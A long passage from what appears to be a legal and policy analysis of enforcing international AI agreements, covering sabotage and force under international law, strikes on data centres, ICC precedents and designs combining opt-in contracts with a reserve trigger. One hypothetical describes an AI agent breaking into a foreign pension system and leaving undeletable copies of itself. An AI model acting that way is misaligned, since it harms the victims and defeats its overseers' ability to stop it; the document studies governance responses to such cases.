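A non-party that allows a huge training run hasn't broken an agreement it never joined, so the coalition would have to find a breach of some other obligation. States have a general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. The International Court of Justice applied it in 1949 against Albania, which had failed to warn British warships about mines in its waters. If the company's agents repeatedly broke into Finnish hospitals and the host government ignored Finland's complaints, Finland would have a plausible case for countermeasures. Its case would be much weaker if the training run had harmed nobody, though Finland could argue that the host had failed to take reasonable care against a serious cross-border danger.

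Only Finland would be an injured state, and the 2001 articles leave open whether the other members may take countermeasures to protect a shared interest. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and lawyers still disagree about the legal basis. A coalition that jointly imposed complete economic isolation would rely on the same disputed basis, but would not be responding to an invasion.

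### Sabotage short of force

States have more legal room for some forms of sabotage than for bombing. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that a US operation to corrupt the data China uses to train AI would probably not amount to a use of force, and that no rule forbids cyber sabotage as such. An operation that caused physical destruction might amount to one. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, as a use of force, although no state has officially called it one.

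Sabotage below that level can still break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think this depends on the intended result, and that an operation meant to dictate China's choices could count as coercion. This complicates deterrence, because a coalition that publicly threatens to sabotage a project unless the host stops it is openly trying to dictate the host's choice. Secret sabotage that merely slows the project may be easier to defend in law, but it doesn't warn anyone else.

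### Article 2(4) and self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A coalition therefore needs a legal basis for threatening force, even if it hopes never to use it.

A state may use force on another state's territory with that state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence. The state hosting the hypothetical company would refuse consent. The Council could authorise force under Article 42 if no permanent member vetoed it, but it has been cautious about using that power against weapons programmes. It authorised force against Iraq in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait, but imposed only sanctions over the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran.

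That leaves Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some states read this literally and hold that a victim must wait for the attack. Others, including the United States and Britain, accept action against an imminent attack. They trace this view to a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation. A looser modern version permits force when the defender has reached its last chance to prevent the attack.

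When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it argued that it had to strike before the reactor began operating. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Most states still reject force against a danger that is only developing.

The last-chance argument suits superintelligence better than it suited Osirak, because people who fear superintelligence expect to have no chance of stopping it once it exists. But self-defence still requires that someone be about to attack. A careless company that may lose control of its model isn't planning an attack, and neither is its government. A state that intended to use its model to disarm its rivals would be a more plausible aggressor, though the rivals would have to show that intention. Corn and Jensen consider it "extremely unlikely" that China's development of AI would qualify as an imminent armed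 attack on the United States.

Because the company is private, the coalition might also argue that a state may act against an armed group abroad when the host government is unwilling or unable to stop it. The United States used this argument to justify acting against Islamic State in Syria. Many governments reject it, and those that accept it still require an actual or imminent attack by the group.

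Powerful states sometimes act without a good legal case. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. According to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, they had no Security Council authorisation, and Iran was not attacking either of them. The law didn't prevent the war, but a coalition of middle powers has more reason than Washington to care about legality. The coalition would need other states to join its sanctions and help it withstand retaliation.

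### What an agreement can authorise

States can't make force against a non-party lawful by agreement among themselves, because of the consent rule and the Charter's priority over other treaties. A treaty that authorised aggression would also be void under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, because states may not contract out of the most basic rules of international law.

Treaty members have more freedom to authorize force on their own territory than against outsiders. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether the Union would still need the Security Council's approval to use force against a member's wishes. An AI agreement could contain similar advance consent, but a state that left could argue that its consent had ended.

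So the middle powers' self-defence clause would give them no new right against the hypothetical company's host, and neither would the right to strike facilities that Scher and colleagues wrote into Article XII. The law might change if many states adopted the same reading of Article 51 and acted on it for years. Until then, the host could treat a strike as an armed attack, defend itself and ask its allies for help.

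### Strikes on data centres

A state with a lawful reason to fight must still choose lawful targets under the law of armed conflict, a separate body of rules. Lawyers had to apply these rules to data centres in March 2026, after Iran responded to the American and Israeli attacks by firing at neighbouring countries. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, possibly by a drone aimed at something else. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that people in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the centres there were still disrupted on 11 March.

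An attacker may target a data centre only if the centre's present or planned use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The prevailing view is that, if in doubt, the attacker must presume the centre is civilian. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military, but an attacker must establish that role before striking. The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether the centres served military purposes. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the attacks likely war crimes, while Just Security says that depends on how the centres were being used and what Iran knew.

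A dangerous training run doesn't fit this test well. If the hypothetical company serves only civilian customers and its government has no military plans for the model, its data centre is a civilian object, however great the risk to humanity. A defence ministry's AI cluster would be a much clearer military target, but its owner is also more likely to retaliate.

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat such a building as a single military target. The International Committee of the Red Cross would require the attacker to count damage to the civilian servers and avoid it where feasible. Under either view, the attacker must consider indirect harm to people, such as patients whose hospital relied on those servers. MIRI's *Article XII* asks states to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is looser than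 the ban on excessive civilian harm.

### Whether outsiders need to be threatened

MIRI argues for a threat of force because a single reckless project could cancel out every party's restraint. Members might also leave the agreement and start racing if they weren't sure they could stop an outsider, so the threat is partly meant to reassure them. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, although the sanctions didn't stop North Korea. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect such threats with or without a treaty. They think any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction.

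Others expect the danger of the race itself to restrain states. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as advocates of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Rivals would then have strong reason to attack a project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a rational state should prefer that nobody races.

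Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are:

| This state's choice | Other state holds back | Other state races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a state that was only 12% confident in its rival's restraint should still hold back. Inspectors could miss a great deal without destroying the agreement, and the parties would hardly need to punish anyone.

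The result depends mainly on the value of racing while the other state holds back, which is 2 in the table. If that value is *x*, the state needs *p* to be above 1/(11 − *x*).

| Value of racing alone (*x*) | Confidence needed in the other state |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 10 or more | No confidence is enough |

Katzke and Futerman disagree with advocates of force about this number. A government that expects a lead to bring lasting dominance would put it above 10 and race whatever its rival did, so only a penalty could stop it. Katzke and Futerman accept that the first superintelligence would be militarily decisive, but they think a state that raced for it would probably end up with a war, an uncontrollable machine or a coup, so the dominance would be worth little or wouldn't last.

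Enforcement depends on what leaders believe, and the evidence about their beliefs is mixed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. Specialists disagree about whether he could be right. Some fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence with no gaps, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence devised the methods. Others expect espionage to erase any lead before it becomes decisive.

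Katzke and Futerman also rely on force more than their conclusion suggests. They write that "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough", so in their account an outsider still holds back partly because it fears an attack. And their argument applies only to governments that accept the danger. The government hosting the hypothetical company doesn't think the model is dangerous, so it has no reason to believe it is in a trust dilemma.

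In one example, a cautious government races to build a superintelligence. American leaders think they would have a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, which they consider just as bad as losing control, so they go ahead. If verification and chip controls cut that 20% to 5%, the same leaders would wait. Threats against an outsider could likewise help restrain the leading states, provided carrying them out didn't start a war.

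### Escalation, mistakes and nuclear weapons

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how China might escalate attacks on an American project. China could begin with cyberattacks, then hire criminals to cut cables or damage power connections, and later kill researchers or fire conventional missiles. The last steps would be nuclear strikes, including explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across much of the country.

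One researcher puts the chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless at about 70%. If it does, he sees a 60% chance that it will attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together, these estimates give deterrence about a 25% chance of working (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) and a 17% chance that China carries out such an attack but the United States doesn't back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The estimates are guesses, but they imply that the dangerous outcome is about two thirds as likely as the intended one.

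One reason for the danger is that AI development has no obvious red line. A state can add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so no single step seems worth a war. Delaney replies that vague lines can still deter, and that small attacks can show a rival where the line is. But this works only if the rival understands the message. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the main governments must already share the beliefs behind such deterrence, and that someone may always miss the message. A government that had never taken superintelligence seriously would probably see an attack on its largest data centre as the start of an ordinary war.

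Threats of sabotage also require rivals to be able to see and reach each other's projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in. Developers that harden their data centres, bury them or spread a training run over many sites make sabotage harder, and may push an attacker towards missiles. Barnett and Scher, whose institute drafted Article XII, rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage and low under an internationally agreed halt.

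States may also hit the wrong target. In the earlier example, only 27% of alarms from a single test were correct, and an air strike is harder to undo than a three-week pause. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, largely because a soil sample seemed to show that it was making an ingredient of nerve gas. No convincing proof appeared, and Sudan lost a major supplier of medicines. An AI cluster is at least as hard to judge from outside as a pharmaceutical factory.

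Even an accurate strike may not end the project. After Osirak, Iraq built up a much larger nuclear programme in secret. A state that lost one data centre could do the same if it still had engineers, stored copies of the model and some way to get chips. The attacker's partners may also suffer, as the Emirates and Bahrain did in March.

Force is most usable against a weak, non-nuclear country that depends on imported chips, but supply controls also work best there. An attacker might hope to keep the fighting limited against a nuclear-armed host such as Russia or North Korea, and Katzke and Futerman warn that this hope could make an attack more likely. Most governments would probably not go beyond sabotage they could deny. The middle-power coalition would be in the weakest position because its plan may require it to deter the United States and China. Britain and France could bring nuclear weapons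 to the coalition, but neither is likely to risk an attack on its own cities to stop a training run in the United States.

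## Designs that combine a trigger with opt-in

A third design uses consent for ordinary supervision and keeps a trigger in reserve for grave dangers. Developers, or the states that host them, agree to routine testing, reporting and inspection, where a violation such as a late incident report wouldn't justify an air strike. Because a contract can't stop a developer that never signed it, the states also list a few dangers, such as a model that nobody can shut down, and reserve the right to act together against the source, whether or not it has agreed to anything.

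The International Criminal Court (ICC) has combined consent and compulsion since 2002. It tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Most of its authority comes from the 125 states that joined it, but it can also try people from states that didn't.

### How a case reaches the court

Under Article 12 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a state that joins accepts the court's jurisdiction. The court can then hear a case if the crime took place on that state's territory or if the accused is one of its citizens. A soldier who commits a war crime in a member state can therefore face trial even if the soldier's own government never accepted the court's jurisdiction.

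Article 12(3) of the Rome Statute lets a non-party accept the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over particular crimes without joining. Ukraine did this in 2014 and 2015, a decade before it became a party. In March 2023 the court issued a warrant for Russian President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Russia has never joined, but the court claims jurisdiction because the alleged crime took place in Ukraine.

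The judges have read the territorial link broadly. In 2018 they decided that the court could consider the deportation of Rohingya people from Myanmar, a non-party, because the victims had crossed into Bangladesh, a party, and the crossing was part of the crime. Similar reasoning would apply to an AI agent that runs on servers in a non-party state and breaks into a hospital's computers in a party state.

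Article 13(b) is the closest thing to a collective-security trigger. It lets the UN Security Council refer a situation to the court under Chapter VII, and a referral does not require the territorial or citizenship link. Under Article 16, the Council can also suspend an investigation for 12 months at a time, but this takes a resolution, so a permanent member can block a suspension with a veto.

The territorial rule has one large exception, for aggression, the crime of planning or starting an unlawful war. The court can't try a non-party's citizens for it unless the Council refers the case. Parties can also opt out of the court's jurisdiction over aggression. Governments were willing to let the court try outsiders' soldiers for war crimes, but not outsiders' leaders for going to war. They might be just as reluctant to give an AI body authority over defence projects.

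### The Darfur and Libya referrals

The UN Security Council has referred two situations to the International Criminal Court. In March 2005 it referred Darfur, a region of Sudan where government forces and allied militias had been killing civilians. The vote was 11 to none, with China and the United States among the four members that abstained. In February 2011 it referred Libya unanimously, eleven days after the uprising there began, which shows that it can act quickly when no permanent member objects.

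Arrests took much longer. The court issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009. He later visited several party states, including Chad, Kenya and South Africa, and none arrested him. In December 2014 the prosecutor suspended active investigation in Darfur and complained that the Council had done nothing about governments that refused to cooperate. The Sudanese army overthrew Bashir in 2019, but Sudan did not hand him over. In October 2025, more than twenty years after the referral, the court convicted its first Darfur suspect, a militia leader who had surrendered in the Central African Republic.

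In Libya the court issued warrants for Muammar Gaddafi, his son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief within four months. Rebels killed Gaddafi, a militia captured the son and never surrendered him, and the judges let Libya try the intelligence chief in its own courts. In January 2025 Italy, a party to the statute, arrested a Libyan prison official on the court's warrant, then flew him home two days later. Germany surrendered another Libyan suspect to the court that December.

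The Council had also limited the support and jurisdiction it gave the court. Both resolutions ordered the referred country to cooperate but only urged other non-parties to do so. They left the court's members to pay the costs, and they exempted personnel from other non-parties who took part in Council-approved operations. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a third referral, of Syria, which the Council's other thirteen members supported.

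An AI body that relied on referral would therefore need to know in advance who would carry out the orders. Chip suppliers and cloud companies could do some of the work that police forces do for the court, if their governments had already committed them to it.

### American sanctions on the court

The United States has never been a party to the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, and a 2002 law authorises the president to use "all means necessary" to free any American the court detains. Afghanistan is a party, and in 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned the court's prosecutor over an investigation there that covered American soldiers and intelligence officers. President Biden lifted those sanctions the next year.

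The present dispute also concerns Israel, another non-party. Palestine joined the court in 2015, and the court later issued warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister over alleged crimes in Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026), the second Trump administration responded by sanctioning the court's prosecutors and nine of its judges. When the administration sanctioned the court's president in August 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected to cases against officials "whose government has not consented to ICC jurisdiction", as Massoud (2026) reported in *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer*.

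The United States has applied that principle selectively. It voted for the Libya referral, and in 2023 it shared evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine with the court, although Russia hadn't consented either.

On 9 October the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court (ICC). Rubio promised to "end the ICC" if it did not end its threats, according to The National's *US sanctions entire ICC for first time in Trump escalation* (2026), and Trump had already called on every member to leave. The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026) reports that temporary licences let the court keep operating for 180 days, until April, while its members negotiate. After that, the court could have trouble paying staff and protecting witnesses, according to Gulf News' *US sanctions on ICC*, which also notes the court's dependence on Microsoft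 products. Banks outside the United States may also drop the court for fear of losing access to the American financial system.

The United States mainly objects to the court's jurisdiction over citizens of non-parties, but its sanctions threaten all the court's work, including cases that member states asked it to take. An AI body could face the same problem if it claimed authority over American developers whenever their models caused harm in a party state, and it would probably depend on American technology even more than the court does. Its member states could reduce the risk by giving routine supervision and the reserve trigger to two legally separate organisations, so that a government angry about the trigger would have less reason to attack the inspectors. The organisations would still have to share evidence in an emergency, and the US government might not respect the distinction.

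### Prevention instead of punishment

The court tries individuals after a crime. A conviction twenty years later still matters to the victims, but an order to pause a training run is useless once the run has finished. The court can also wait for proof beyond reasonable doubt, which nobody could have about a harm that hasn't happened yet. An AI body would have to act on weaker evidence, so it should start with measures it can easily reverse.

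States consent to the court's jurisdiction on behalf of their citizens, whereas a developer consents for itself under an opt-in contract. An AI body could require both, with states joining a treaty and developers signing contracts.

The court's deference to national courts would transfer better. Under Article 17, it may not take a case that a state is investigating unless that state is unwilling or unable to investigate genuinely. Signs of unwillingness include unjustified delay and proceedings meant to shield the accused. An AI body could likewise give the developer's own regulator the first chance to act, with a deadline measured in days.

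A note to Article IX of the draft treaty that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that states could use criminal law preventively, perhaps by extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. A researcher who hoped to travel or change jobs might then refuse to join a forbidden project, even in a country that had signed no relevant treaty. But if states added such a crime to the Rome Statute, a party that rejected the amendment could exempt its own citizens and territory.

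### AI proposals with a power in reserve

Some proposals hold control over the supply of chips in reserve as a means of enforcement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) starts with national rules for large training runs and an international agency to monitor and harmonise them. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency by making access to the best chips depend on accepting oversight. The agency could do its routine work by consent, while states that refused oversight would find it harder to build large data centres.

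*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes giving each AI chip a security processor that could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it did next. The processors could apply agreed rules automatically, and states might add a discretionary power to enforce them. In effect, a country would accept supervision by buying the chips. Two rival blocs that distrusted each other's engineering could each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs disagreed.

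Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000. If someone has tampered with *n* devices, the chance of testing at least one of them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Doctored devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling would therefore probably catch an attempt to equip a large secret data centre but could easily miss a few dozen chips. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would escape the system, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models.

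The most elaborate combination, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, extends mutual assured AI malfunction, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described as a standoff based on threats of sabotage. Member states would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would concentrate most frontier compute in a few secure sites and supervise the work there. AI research above a compute threshold could take place only at these sites, and the threshold would fall as training methods improved. Members would use the finished models for approved purposes on chips that the organisation tracked.

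If a member broke the rules, the organisation could restrict its access to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power, with more votes needed for each harsher step. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could also switch off computing facilities remotely, and in an extreme case a single state could attack a facility. The facilities would be far from cities to limit deaths from an attack.

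With forty members, twelve could shut down a site over the objections of the other twenty-eight. Neither the United States nor China could veto a shutdown of its own project. But both would have a strong reason not to join, since any twelve governments with a grievance could switch off computers that the American or Chinese economy relied on. The strategy allows the required percentage of members to be higher, even above half, which would make abuse harder and deadlock more likely.

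The reserved right to attack depends on the members' advance consent, so it wouldn't make a strike on a non-party lawful. A remote switch also wouldn't work on an outsider's chips unless they contained one. The strategy relies partly on pressure to get outsiders to join. France, Britain and other European states would form an early coalition and announce, in deliberately vague terms, what would lead them to intervene. The strategy leaves open whether this would do more good than harm.

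Other proposals focus on the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly rely more on consent. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country, and in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, both governments have their own reasons to accept limits, and audits can reassure each about the other. A trigger would still be useful against a third country or a company that expected to gain by racing.

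The September leaders' call roughly combines a trigger with opt-in, but its trigger leads only to a meeting. More than 30 political leaders have now endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS.

### A break-in by a member's agent

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a foreign government's pension system on day 0. The agent's developer is based in a party state and has signed an opt-in contract, and the victim state is also a party. The developer notices the break-in on day 10.

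If the states have only a trigger, they first have to decide whether the incident is severe enough to activate it. An agent that read some files probably hasn't crossed the threshold, so the victim can only ask the developer's government for help. That government can move quickly if it wants to. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the American order against Anthropic's models in June followed a 24-hour scramble. If the agent was stopping pension payments across the country, the parties could act together, but the developer's government would still have to enforce any order to switch the agent off.

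With only an opt-in contract, the developer must report within 72 hours, by day 13. The body asks for the agent's logs and sends evaluators. If the developer refuses to admit them or suspend the agent, an emergency arbitrator could order it to do both by about day 27. If the developer ignores the order, the body could take a penalty from the developer's deposit and go to court.

The combined design works the same way until day 13. Suppose the evaluators then discover that the agent has left copies of itself on other servers and that the developer can't delete them. On day 16 the body refers the case to the party states, and the developer's government has 48 hours to suspend the agent and trace the copies. If the government does nothing by day 18, the other parties can refuse to buy from the developer or supply it with chips. If the evaluators find only an ordinary break-in, the body handles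 it under the contract and doesn't use the trigger.

The details would be harder to settle if the developer were American and the pension system Chinese. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would warrant using it. An agreement between them would have to start by defining those incidents.

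### A training run in a non-party state

In the other case, the company in the non-party state has its government's support. It starts training on 100,000 H100 chips and plans to use 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the parties' threshold. At the realistic speed used earlier, the training run passes the threshold on the third day and finishes on about the twenty-ninth.

A former employee alerts the parties on day 8. The parties can only roughly check the employee's story from outside. They give the host government a week to reply, and on day 16, with the run about 55% complete, they find that the company has crossed the threshold.

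With only a trigger, the parties can now stop selling chips to the company and cut off any computing power it rents from them. If the company owns all 100,000 chips, neither measure delays the current run. If it rents half of them from a cloud provider in a party state, the remaining 45% of the work takes twice as long, and training ends on about day 43 instead of day 29, giving the parties two more weeks to negotiate. They could also ask the Security Council for a binding order or consider sabotage or force, with the problems those involve.

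With only opt-in contracts, the body has no authority over the company. It can invite the company to sign and publish what it knows.

The combined design gives the parties the same powers and limits as the trigger. It adds an easier way for the host to end the restrictions, modelled on Article 12(3). The host could let inspectors in for this one training run without joining anything, and the parties would lift their restrictions if the inspectors found the run safe. A government worried about its chip supply might agree to that, but one that wanted the model for its armed forces would probably refuse.

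| Case and design | Who may act | On what evidence | How soon | What stops them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in, trigger only | The developer's government; all parties if the harm is grave | The victim's records and anything the developer discloses | Possibly within a day of learning about it | Too little harm, or a government that protects the developer |
| Break-in, opt-in only | The body and an arbitrator | The agent's logs and the developer's staff | Report by day 13, order by about day 27 | A developer that ignores the order |
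| Break-in, combined | The body, then the parties if the danger is grave | The same evidence as under the contract | Referral on day 16, joint action from day 18 | Parties that don't want to lose the developer's models |
| Training run, trigger only | The parties | A tip, satellite images and power use | Day 16 | Chips the company already owns, a veto, or fear of war |
| Training run, opt-in only | Nobody | Only what outsiders can see | Never | The company has signed nothing |
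| Training run, combined | The parties, plus inspectors if the host agrees | The same outside evidence, plus one inspection if the host agrees | Day 16, or earlier if the host admits inspectors | The same obstacles as with a trigger alone |

The combined design does best in the break-in case, because inspectors already inside the company can tell an ordinary incident from a grave one. In the training case it is only slightly better than a trigger alone. Its advantage would be larger if the chips had the security processors that Aarne and Petrie propose, since the parties might then be able to restrict the run remotely, but developers already own a great many chips without these processors.

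### Whether a reserve trigger scares off volunteers

A developer might hesitate to show anything to inspectors whose findings could lead to sanctions. Advocates of the combined design reply that the trigger also applies to developers who don't opt in, so staying out doesn't protect them. How strong this reply is depends on whether opting in makes a mistaken trigger more or less likely.

In the earlier model of membership, with a penalty of 50, an honest member could expect 3.5 a year and a non-member 0. Suppose any developer would lose 100 from a mistaken trigger, and a non-member has a 2% chance of suffering one each year. A non-member can then expect −2 a year instead of 0.

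| Member's yearly chance of a mistaken trigger | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5%, because inspectors can clear it | 3 | −2 | Join |
| 2%, the same as an outsider | 1.5 | −2 | Join |
| 6%, because inspectors find more to question | −2.5 | −2 | Stay out |

With these numbers, a trigger deters developers from joining only if joining raises the risk above 5.5%. The body can keep the risk lower by restricting how it uses what members disclose. It might pass a report to the states only if the danger is continuing or the developer has disobeyed an order to address it. American aviation regulators similarly waive penalties for pilots who promptly report certain unintentional violations.

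States have similar worries. The Philippines left the ICC in 2019, after the prosecutor began examining killings in its war on drugs. But the court kept its authority over crimes committed while the country was a member, and in March 2025 a later Philippine government arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to The Hague. An AI agreement could similarly keep authority over what a developer did while it was a member, but would still need a willing government to enforce it.

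The ICC's jurisdiction over outsiders has not persuaded powerful states such as the United States, Russia, China and India to join, and the United States is trying to destroy the court. A threat is likely to work better if the outsider also finds the deal acceptable. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal.

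The United States can make that threat because it has so much influence over the chip supply. A coalition seeking similar leverage over the United States would probably need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, all of which depend on American military support. Rubio used the same dependence in October, when he warned allies protected by American troops to bring the ICC under control.
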